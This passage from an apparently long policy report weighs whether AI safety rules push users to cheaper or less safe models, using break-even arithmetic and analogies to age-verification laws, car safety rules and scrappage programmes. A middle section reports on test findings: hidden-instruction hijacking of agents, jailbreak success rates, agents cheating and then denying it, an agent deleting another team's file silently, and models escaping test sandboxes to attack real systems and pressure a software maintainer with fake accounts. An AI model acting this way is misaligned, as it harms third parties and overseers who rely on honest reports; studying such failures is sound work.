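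If a gap that large doesn't move most customers, another 1 percent won't either, but a rule might displace the few who are already close to switching. Most of the evidence also concerns businesses that pay by the token, which tells us little about people who use chatbots for free. Aubakirova and colleagues describe one hint of how much free access matters. Programming often made up more than 80 percent of the use of models from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In late November 2025 the mix broadened to include more role-play and academic work, at about the time that some consumer apps began offering an xAI model for free.

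### The growth of cheap and Chinese models

In 2026 many OpenRouter customers moved to cheaper models. According to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), models that cost less than $1 per million input tokens received 18 percent of requests in January and 41 percent in June. Chinese open-weight models had as little as 1.2 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in some weeks of late 2024. They averaged 13 percent over the following year and passed 50 percent in early 2026.

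Safety rules are a poor explanation for this. Chinese models were already gaining quickly in the second half of 2025, and a compliance cost of around 1 percent is tiny compared with a 90 percent price difference. Price isn't the whole explanation either, because open-weight models were already cheap when hardly anyone used them. Aubakirova and colleagues found that use jumped when developers released strong new models such as DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, and stayed up afterwards. Customers seem to look first for a model that is good enough for the task, then consider price.

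Shifts toward open-weight models can reverse. Demirer and colleagues found that these models' share of tokens rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December, after xAI released a popular closed model for programming.

Token counts also exaggerate how many people have switched. By early 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, generated more of OpenRouter's traffic than people did and used about 15 times as many tokens per request. A single company that switches its coding agents to a Chinese model can outweigh thousands of people asking questions. So the figures show that businesses with large bills look for cheap models, but not that poorer people do.

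### Adoption in poorer countries

People in poorer countries use AI much less. World Bank researchers estimated that in spring 2025 about 24 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8 percent in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7 percent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 percent in low-income ones. Microsoft's diffusion report for the second half of 2025 estimated that 24.7 percent of working-age people in the Global North, online or not, used generative AI products, compared with 14.1 percent in the Global South. Microsoft extrapolates from usage data for its own products, so its figures for countries with few Windows computers are less certain.

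Subscription prices can't explain most of this gap, because the basic version of ChatGPT is free. People also need a device, a connection they can afford and a reason to use the product. Language matters too. Microsoft researchers estimated that, after accounting for income and infrastructure, the share of people using AI is about 20 percent lower in countries whose main languages have little digital text. On OpenRouter, 83 percent of tokens are in English.

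Microsoft's figures on DeepSeek's chatbot suggest that availability matters as well as price. The chatbot is free and doesn't require a credit card, and Microsoft estimated that people in Africa used it two to four times as much as people elsewhere. But its largest market shares were in China (89 percent), Belarus (56 percent), Cuba (49 percent) and Russia (43 percent). OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in any of those countries, so people there turned to DeepSeek largely because of politics and sanctions. In Africa, ChatGPT is also free and widely available, so price explains at most part of DeepSeek's popularity there. Microsoft also pointed to promotion by Chinese companies such as Huawei.

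OpenRouter's regional data can't settle the matter. Asia's share of spending rose from about 13 to 31 percent over the year to November 2025, but Aubakirova and colleagues assigned customers to regions by billing address. Asia includes Japan and Singapore as well as Bangladesh, and the customers are mostly app makers rather than end users.

For many people in the poorest countries, the realistic alternative to a regulated chatbot is no chatbot. If a provider responds to a rule by withdrawing from a low-income country where fewer than 1 in 100 internet users had its product, few people lose access. The larger loss falls on people who would have started using it later, and counts of users who left won't include them.

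### What happened after US states required age checks

Since 2023, many US states have required pornography sites to check that visitors are adults, and a tick box is not enough. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) counts 25 states with active laws in January 2026. The methods include uploading an identity document, having software estimate age from the visitor's face, and showing a digital credential. These checks are free for visitors, but they take time and reduce privacy, much as an identity check for a chatbot would.

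David Lang and four colleagues published the most informative study of the effects in 2025. They used Google search data from January 2022 to October 2024 and registered their plan before running the analysis. For each state with a law, they built a comparison from a weighted mix of states without one, choosing the weights so that the two had similar search patterns before the law. Three months after the laws passed, the differences were:

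| Searches for | Change compared with similar states |
|---|---|
| Pornhub, the largest site that complied | −51% |
| XVideos, the largest site that did not comply | +48.1% |
| VPNs, which hide a user's location | +23.6% |

Lang and colleagues repeated the analysis with many different states, dates and methods, and the pattern held. This is good evidence that people moved from a regulated product to an unregulated one.

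The two percentages have different bases, so they don't mean that nearly everyone who left Pornhub went to XVideos. If Pornhub started with 100 searches and XVideos with 40, Pornhub would lose 51 and XVideos would gain about 19. Lang and colleagues thought the laws had probably reduced visits to such sites overall. Some who stopped searching may have been minors, whom the laws were meant to keep out.

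Searches are also an imperfect measure of use. Regular visitors can type in an address or use a bookmark, and people with a VPN can appear to be in another state. Google's data don't include income, so the study can't show whether poorer people were more likely to switch.

A more serious weakness for the comparison with AI is that in most of these states Pornhub complied by blocking visitors instead of checking their ages. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) cites a report that Pornhub had blocked 23 states by February 2026. Most users therefore could not prove their age and stay, so the fall in searches mainly measures what people do when a product disappears. It is a better guide to what would happen if an AI provider withdrew from a market than to the effect of a small price rise or a quick check at sign-up.

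The laws also leave a legal alternative, because they apply only to sites where more than about a third of the content is sexual. They don't cover Reddit, a large discussion site that hosts some pornography. An AI law that applies only to companies above a certain size or to products sold for a certain purpose has similar gaps.

### Limits on AI therapy

Illinois made a rule of the second kind in August 2025. According to *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), its law prohibits AI systems from delivering therapy, making diagnoses or dealing directly with clients unless a licensed professional supervises them. Nevada and Utah have also restricted chatbots in mental healthcare.

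*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) cites evidence that almost half of people with mental health conditions have used a chatbot for psychological support. Many use general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which their makers don't sell as therapy and which such laws often don't cover.

In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that some therapy apps had blocked users in Illinois, while others had made no changes and were waiting for the law to become clearer. The maker of Ash, one of the apps that left, told people in Illinois that the state had banned the app while leaving general chatbots free to cause harm. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but people who lost Ash could still ask a general chatbot the same questions.

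Nobody appears to have measured how many people did. The law could have led more people to use general chatbots, see therapists or go without help, and the harm would be different in each case. A study like Lang's could compare searches for therapy apps, general chatbots and local therapists in Illinois with those in similar states, though any one therapy app may get too few searches for that to work well.

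The legal alternative may be out of reach for people with little money. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* describes a coaching tool from Grow Therapy, a company that connects patients with more than 25,000 licensed clinicians. The company monitors clients' conversations with the tool between therapy sessions, of which there have been 352,649. A person must already be in therapy to use it, so people who turned to a chatbot because they couldn't afford a therapist are the least likely to have access to a supervised one.

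### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order made Anthropic withdraw the models, its best AI products, for nearly three weeks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the government cited national security and that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

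CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* reports that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, including Americans, because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. The government hadn't ordered a general shutdown. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reported on July 1 that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls without explaining them.

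Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* reports that a few weeks after the order, the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model and then published the model's parameters. It says the two events revived a debate about whether safeguards give foreign rivals an advantage.

The order was a security restriction on who could use the models. It wasn't a safety mandate, because it didn't require Anthropic to test them, document them or make them safer. The sequence of events also doesn't show that anybody moved from Claude to Kimi. Moonshot must have been developing K3 well before June 12, and Anthropic had restored its models by the start of July, perhaps before K3 came out. Customers who lost access in between could have used an older Claude model or one from OpenAI or Google. To show that the order led users to switch to Kimi, a researcher would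 need weekly usage figures for all of these models, preferably by country, and would have to separate the effect of the order from the surge of interest after any strong new release.

The episode is better evidence about how companies respond to rules that depend on who the user is. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality checks. A company that can't tell which users a rule covers may have to cut off or check all of them, and either response affects many people the rule doesn't cover.

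## Whether the alternatives are less safe

Users who switch from a regulated AI product to another become less safe only if the new one is more dangerous. AI has no equivalent of car crash records, so the best evidence comes from tests that count how often a model fails its user or helps someone do harm.

### What the tests measure

Most of the public results come from two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026.

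| Test | What the testers do | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking | Hide instructions in emails or documents that an AI agent reads | The agent obeys the attacker, for example by sending out passwords |
| Misuse | Ask for help with a crime or a weapon, often with a jailbreak | The model helps |
| Cheating | Give an agent an ordinary task that has a tempting shortcut | The agent fakes the result or breaks a rule |
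| Cyber capability | Tell the model to attack a simulated network | None: a high score shows ability, which attackers and defenders can both use |

Hijacking and cheating mostly hurt the model's user, although a hijacked agent can also send scam emails to strangers. Misuse and cyberattacks hurt third parties.

Gray Swan's cheating test covers 25 scenarios, and the score is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without telling anyone. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

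### New and old models from one developer

Newer models cheated less in Gray Swan's test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs, and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1 percent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent, while the newer Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0 to 19.5 percent. Flash is Google's cheaper line, so part of that gap may come from model size, not age. The margin of error is also wide. For Opus 5.5 it runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the improvement over Opus 5 is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

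UK AISI found no such trend when it looked for cheating on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 percent), GPT-5.5 in 54 (11.4 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6 percent), according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). Differences that small could easily be due to chance. UK AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of them would not admit to cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

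How often an agent cheats can depend more on the task than on the model. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a test by the evaluation group METR in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts, many times the rate of any Claude model in the UK test. Scores are therefore comparable only within one test. Depending on the task, a user who stays on last year's model might be three times as likely to have an agent cheat, or no more likely.

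### Expensive and cheap models of the same date

OpenAI released its flagship GPT-6.2 Astra together with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Gray Swan lists both under November 17, 2026, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon under the following day. The score on the two misuse tests is the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds.

| Model | Cheating | Chemical weapons misuse | Biological weapons misuse |
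|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Someone who moves from OpenAI's expensive model, Astra, to its cheap one, Sol, gives up very little safety on these measures. The gap between developers is much larger. xAI's Grok 4.7, a hosted model from another large American company, cheated in 50.9 percent of runs.

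The research group FAR.AI found a similar range in how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that less than $300 was enough to defeat the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

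Cheap models sometimes have weaker safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, was the one that refused none of the toxin sequences in the biology test described earlier. Which models are safer also depends on the hazard. Faisal reports that Google's newest models, which cheated more than OpenAI's, were among the best at resisting hidden instructions. Still, a customer who switches to a cheaper model from the same company, or moves between careful companies, probably faces about the same risk as before.

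### Hosted and open-weight models

The evidence that alternatives are more dangerous is strongest for Chinese open-weight models, and much of it began with *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025 by NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they processed. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent scam emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

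The comparison doesn't isolate open weights as the cause, because one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is open-weight too. The agency also announced the results as proof of American dominance, which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere.

DeepSeek also cost more than one of the American models, which was 35 percent less expensive on average for similar performance. By 2026 that had changed. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the newer DeepSeek V4 was more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, it ranged from 53 percent less expensive to 41 percent more expensive.

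Later Chinese models have done better on some tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system that keeps refining its attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones.

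GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were uneven. It refused most of 30 requests that stated a criminal purpose, even with a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI asked it to build working attacks on software without saying why, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did.

The same weakness appeared in the next two models. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, which sells Claude, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.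 AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests by Irregular, a security research firm.

The four open-weight models in Gray Swan's tracker scored between 16.6 and 44.1 percent on cheating. All four did worse than the best seven hosted models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, but better than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

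These tests are better suited to assessing misuse by attackers than safety for ordinary users. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but it tested the American models as the public gets them, with their filters on. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests, describes the same approach as simulating a motivated attacker. An attacker can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound for misuse. A shopkeeper who uses GLM-5.2 through an app may get filters added by the hosting company, and CAISI notes that tests through such services could give different results.

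### Languages with little digital text

Many poorer users write in languages that AI companies have tested less. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. At least one translation got a useful answer from GPT-4 for 79 percent of the requests, while the English originals almost never did.

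GPT-4 is an old model, but more recent work shows that the problem remains. Government institutes from several countries, led by Singapore's, tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, with more than 6,000 translated prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that the strength of safeguards varied by language and type of harm. AI graders and human reviewers also differed in how reliably they judged the answers, so automated tests may miss failures in the languages where failures are most common.

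If a company builds its safeguards mainly for English, a Swahili speaker gets less protection from the regulated product and so gives up less by leaving it. A rule that funds more English-language testing would also do less for that person.

### When the more capable model is more dangerous

A new car is usually safer than an old one for its driver and no worse for anyone else, but a new AI model may be both better at refusing to help criminals and much more useful to any criminal who gets past its safeguards. UK AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy without deliberately including a way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in every time, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results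 show what the models can do, not what the public can get them to do.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Faisal. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

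UK AISI disclosed a separate incident in which agents took sustained action against real people and organizations. During its test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

UK AISI later replayed the scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear outside a test.

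These incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, which differ greatly from ordinary chatbot use, but they show that an older or weaker model can be safer for third parties because it would fail at the same attack. The newer Claude models' behavior shows that the danger doesn't have to grow with every release.

In one case at OpenAI, the older model was the safer choice. The company shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. Customers kept using the existing models until November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker. If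 a law had caused that delay, critics could have counted every customer who waited as displaced, but waiting probably made those customers safer.

Open-weight models have so far been less capable than the best hosted ones, which limits the harm they can do. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, the open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best models completed it in six and seven of ten.

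Openly available models are closing the gap. GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 of the same attack. Its successor, GLM-5.3, completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks in Irregular's tests, the most Irregular has recorded for an openly available model. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes UK AISI's warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's best cyber capabilities become available without safeguards.

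### Break-even displacement for AI

The test results can go into the break-even formula if it is written in terms of ratios. Let r be how many times as harmful the alternative is as the old product, or hA / h0, and let s be the share of the old harm that the rule removes. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by h0 gives a break-even displacement of

s / (r − 1 + s).

In the invented example with harms of 10, 7 and 20, r is 2 and s is 0.3, which gives 0.3/1.3, or 23 percent as before.

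Tests supply r for some choices. Nobody has measured s, because nobody has compared the harm from AI products before and after a safety law. The table therefore assumes that a weak rule removes 10 percent of the harm and a strong one removes 50 percent. It also assumes that harm is proportional to the failure rate, so an agent that attackers hijack 12 times as often does its owner 12 times as much harm.

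| What the user does | r | Source of r | Break-even, weak rule | Break-even, strong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Email agent:** leaves an American model for DeepSeek R1-0528 | 12 | Measured, hijacking tests, 2025 | 0.9% | 4.3% |
| **Email agent:** leaves for a model that resists hijacking equally well | 1 | Assumed | 100% | 100% |
| **Office agent:** keeps Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 5.5 | 3.4 | Measured, cheating | 3.9% | 17% |
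| **Office agent:** leaves Claude Fable 5.2 for the worst open-weight model | 10.8 | Measured, cheating | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| **Office agent:** leaves Gemini 3.8 Flash for the same open-weight model | 0.7 | Measured, cheating | None | None |
| **Chatbot advice:** moves to a slightly worse chatbot | 1.2 | Assumed | 33% | 71% |
| **Misuse:** switches to an unguarded model that is just as capable | 11.8 | Measured, jailbreak tests, 2025; equal capability assumed | 0.9% | 4.4% |
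| **Misuse:** switches to an unguarded model that is less capable | 1.8 | Measured on two different models; combination assumed | 11% | 38% |

For a small firm whose agent reads its email, whether the alternative is less safe depends on which open-weight model the firm would switch to. Based on the 2025 figures for DeepSeek, a weak rule does net harm once about one customer in 110 switches. If the alternative resists hijacking as well as the old product did, switching does no net harm, however many customers do it. GLM-5.2 falls between these cases, since public attacks failed against it but tailored ones worked sooner than they did against closed models.

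The margin of error in the tests matters nearly as much. If the true cheating rate of Claude Opus 5.5 were 7.8 percent, the top of its range, the older Opus 5 would be only 1.8 times as likely to cheat, and a strong rule could displace 38 percent of users before doing net harm. If the rate were 1.2 percent, the bottom of the range, the rule could displace about 4 percent.

The Gemini row shows how the formula's sign can reverse. Suppose a weak rule cuts the cheating rate of Gemini 3.8 Flash from 62.8 to about 56.5 percent. The worst open-weight model cheats in 44.1 percent of runs, so customers who switch to it are better off than those who stay. The denominator, r − 1 + s, is then negative, as it is whenever r is less than 1 − s, and displacement adds to the benefit of the rule. A strong rule would cut the rate to 31.4 percent. Customers who switched would miss about 40 percent of that improvement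 but would still be better off than before the rule.

People who ask free chatbots about things like a rash or a debt are the largest group of cost-sensitive users and the one with the least evidence, so the 1.2 for them in the table is a guess. Artificial Analysis left out harms that depend heavily on judgment or context, such as bias, manipulation and privacy. Gray Swan does test for sycophancy, meaning a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and for manipulative "dark patterns." Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0 percent on sycophancy and 30.7 percent on dark patterns. But nobody has shown how often these behaviors lead users to make bad decisions, or whether they are worse in the products that displaced users choose.

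The misuse rows need a different reading, because someone planning a crime usually switches models to avoid the safeguards, not to save money. The first row assumes that harm depends only on how often a model complies with malicious requests, which is 94 percent of the time for DeepSeek and 8 percent for the American models. The second also accounts for capability, reducing the alternative's harm in proportion to success rates of one in ten for Kimi K3 and an average of 6.5 in ten for the two best models. That raises the break-even point for a weak rule from 0.9 to 11 percent. If the unguarded model could complete fewer than about one in twelve of the attacks that the best models can, r would fall below 1 and pushing criminals towards it would not add to the harm. As open-weight models catch up, r rises back towards 11.8.

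Higher prices push few criminals to open-weight models. They could still harm third parties by pushing honest customers to those models, because attackers could hijack the customers' agents. For example, a small firm's agent could start sending scam emails to the firm's clients.

The measured rows all assume that everyone who leaves makes the same choice. Suppose instead that one in ten displaced customers moves to a model 12 times as harmful, and the other nine move to a product as safe as the old one. The average r is then 2.1, and the break-even displacement is about 8 percent for a weak rule and 31 percent for a strong one. Passing on the cost of Anthropic's current filters would displace roughly 1 percent of use, well below either limit. Its 2025 filters would have displaced an estimated 14 to 21 percent, which is above the limit for a weak rule but below the limit for a strong one.

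## Rules for existing systems and the timing of new duties

Lawmakers can't control what a Chinese open-weight model costs, but they decide whether a new rule covers products already on the market and when it takes effect. If the rule exempts the old version of a product, that version keeps a cost advantage over the new one, and its provider has a reason to keep selling it.

### How an exemption keeps old products in use

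Exempting existing products from a new rule is known as grandfathering. In the standard account, published in 2006, the environmental economist Robert Stavins called such rules vintage-differentiated because a product's obligations depend on its age. Lawmakers like them partly because building pollution controls into a new factory usually costs less than adding them to an old one, and partly because owners think it unfair to change the rules after they have invested. Existing companies also lobby for exemptions because the burden then falls on future competitors. The drawback is that owners run their old equipment for longer, which is known as the Gruenspecht effect.

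US exhaust standards, for example, have cut pollution from new vehicles but barely affect older ones. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, 2022) found that air pollution per mile from new vehicles has fallen by more than 99 percent since the 1960s, and that the standards caused at least half of the decline. Emissions rise quickly as vehicles age, and vehicles more than 10 to 15 years old produce most of the pollution.

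An exemption can also discourage owners from improving their existing systems. Under the US Clean Air Act, older coal power plants could operate without costly pollution controls unless their owners made a "major modification." In 1999 the government began suing power companies over upgrades it considered major. The economists James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that companies then spent less on upgrading the plants most at risk of losing their exemption, but they found no clear effect on emissions.

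In the break-even example, the harms were 10 for the old product, 7 for the regulated one and 20 for the unregulated one. An exemption reduces harm by 10 for each person who stays with the old product instead of going to the unregulated one, and increases it by 3 for each person who would otherwise have accepted the regulated one. It therefore does net harm only if it holds back more than ten people who would have moved to the regulated product for every three it keeps away from the unregulated one.

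People who stay on an exempt version can miss out on more safety over time, because newer versions may become safer for reasons unrelated to the rule. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5 cheated about three times as often as its successor. The gap widens with each such release, which is a reason to put an end date on the exemption.

### Long notice

Carmakers redesign each model every few years, and adding a feature during a redesign is cheaper than changing a car already in production. India's six-airbag proposal gave them only about nine months to comply, and the government postponed it, citing supply-chain problems.

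Jacobsen and colleagues estimated that introducing the exhaust standards of the 2000s one year earlier would have been worth $20 billion to $30 billion. Delaying them a year to give more notice would presumably have cost about as much.

Advance notice reduces costs only if companies know what to prepare for. Companies had two years to prepare for most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, but the technical standards and the national authorities meant to oversee compliance were both late. In its 2026 amendments, the EU cited both delays as reasons compliance became a heavier burden than expected.

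AI developers need less notice than carmakers for some safeguards, because they release new models more often. Most hosted models last less than two years, so a developer given two years' notice can usually build the safeguard into the next model without changing the current one, but users go without it in the meantime.

### Rising percentages

NHTSA phased in its stability-control rule. Each manufacturer had to put the system on at least 55 percent of the light vehicles it built in the year from September 2008, 75 percent the next year and 95 percent the year after. From September 2011 every new light vehicle had to have it. NHTSA had proposed 30, 60 and 90 percent for the first three years.

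A manufacturer that beat its target could count the surplus towards a later year's target, but not after the final deadline. For example, a company that built a million vehicles a year and put stability control on 650,000 in the first year would have beaten its target by 100,000. It could then have met the second year's target of 750,000 by equipping 650,000.

The schedule let each company choose which models went first, so a company could leave its cheapest cars until last. Buyers of those cars paid no more in the meantime, but they also went without the protection. The first target was below the 71 percent that carmakers already planned to reach by 2011, so it probably displaced almost nobody and mainly affected companies that were behind the rest.

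An AI law could require filters on a rising share of each provider's conversations. Providers would probably start with their expensive models, where a filter adds the smallest percentage to the cost, and leave free services until last. By the earlier estimates, passing on the cost of Anthropic's 2025 filters would have displaced 14 to 21 percent of use, compared with about 1 percent for its filters a year later.

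Whether free users would gain from waiting a year for the cheaper filter depends on whether displaced users come back. Suppose the harms are again 10, 7 and 20, and the expensive filter displaces 17.5 percent of users.

| Choice | Harm in year 1 | Harm in year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now; displaced users return in year 2 | 9.3 | 7.1 | 16.4 |
| Wait a year for the cheaper filter | 10 | 7.1 | 17.1 |
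| Start now; displaced users stay away | 9.3 | 9.3 | 18.6 |

It is better to start new duties at once if people return as soon as the product becomes cheaper, but to wait if they have downloaded an open-weight model and got used to it.

### Buying before the deadline

A rule that applies to all new units from a single date gives buyers a reason to buy before that date. In January 2001 the EPA published strict soot limits for new heavy trucks, starting with 2007 models. Trucking companies expected the new engines to cost thousands of dollars more and worried that they would break down, so many bought trucks in 2006. US sales of the heaviest trucks fell from about 284,000 in 2006 to about 151,000 in 2007.

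A housing slump and weak demand for freight explain part of that fall. The economists Katherine Rittenhouse and Matthew Zaragoza-Watkins tried to isolate the rule's effect and found that sales jumped in the months before the deadline, then slumped by about the same amount. Most of the early purchases moved by only a few months, but every truck bought early kept its old engine for life. Companies had known the date for six years, so long notice alone didn't prevent the rush.

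AI customers can stockpile an open-weight model for free by downloading it the day before a rule takes effect, though they can't do this with a hosted model. Developers can also release a product early to qualify for an exemption.

### Paying owners to scrap old cars

Governments can speed up turnover by paying people to give up old products. Around 2009, during a deep recession, the United States and 14 European countries subsidized drivers who replaced their old cars.

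| | United States | Germany | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 months | 9 months | 11 months |
| Budget | $3 billion | €5 billion | €85 million |
| Replacement required | New car | New car | For gasoline cars, one up to about 9 years old |
| Main result | A rise in sales, then an equal fall | About 1 million extra sales | Scrapping of old gasoline cars doubled |

In the United States, the rise in car sales was completely offset by a fall in the following months, according to research reviewed in *Money for nothing?* (Vrijburg and Dimitropoulos, 2025). The program replaced about 700,000 cars, but it mostly paid people to buy a little sooner.

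Germany paid €2,500 to anyone who scrapped a car at least nine years old and bought a new one. Helm, Koch and Rohlf (2023), in *The Effects of Cash for Clunkers on Local Air Quality*, compared districts with many eligible cars to districts with few. They estimated that about half of the 2 million subsidized buyers would have bought a car anyway, so the government spent about €5,000 for each extra sale. Sales afterwards returned to their usual level instead of falling below it, although the program could still have drawn a small number of sales from each of several later years.

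Helm and colleagues suggest that the German program worked better because it was larger and lasted longer. Its length also affects the comparison. Most of the American reversal came within eight months of that program's start, whereas the German program was still running eight months after its own start. A German who bought in February instead of August would therefore count as someone who would have bought anyway, not as part of a later slump.

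The German result was also unusual. *Effectiveness of Car Scrappage Schemes* (Svoboda, Fanta and Mošovský, 2023) compared the European programs and found statistically significant effects on new-car registrations in Germany and Slovakia, and more limited effects in Greece and Italy. Germany spent more on its program than all the other countries combined.

Requiring participants to buy a new car excludes many poorer households, which usually buy used ones. The Dutch program let owners of old gasoline cars replace them with used cars, and the scrapping rate for those old cars roughly doubled. About 40 percent of the extra scrapping came from people who sold their old car sooner. Between 3 and 7 percent of participants with gasoline cars bought a newer car than they had intended.

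To get the subsidy, owners of old diesel cars had to buy one that was almost new. Vrijburg and Dimitropoulos found that this rule mostly discouraged owners of polluting diesels from taking part. They estimated that the environmental benefits were worth about 30 percent of the subsidy for gasoline cars and 48 percent for diesels. These figures leave out the benefits of safer cars and of giving money to poorer households.

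Paying AI users to switch models would probably waste more money, since most customers leave a leading hosted model within months anyway. If a government did pay them, the Dutch experience suggests it should let them choose any compliant model, including a small or cheap one.

### Charging more for old cars that pollute

Governments can also retire old products by making them more expensive to keep. US states and local governments generally charge more to register newer, cleaner cars, which encourages people to keep old ones. Jacobsen and colleagues modeled fees that matched the pollution damage from each type and age of car. They estimated a gain of about $300 billion, mainly because owners would scrap old cars sooner. Nearly all cars aged 25 or more would disappear. Charging the fees only on new cars would do net harm, because people would keep their old ones even longer.

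Poorer households would pay much of the cost, because they drive older, dirtier cars. They would also benefit from cleaner air, since people in low-income areas breathe more traffic pollution. The government could return the money to them, but each household's gain would depend on how it did so.

The closest AI equivalent would be a surcharge on old hosted models. It would fall hardest on small firms that haven't had the time or money to test newer ones. If the surcharge exceeded the cost of switching, some firms would move to a regulated model, but others might choose an unregulated one.

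### What the EU AI Act exempts

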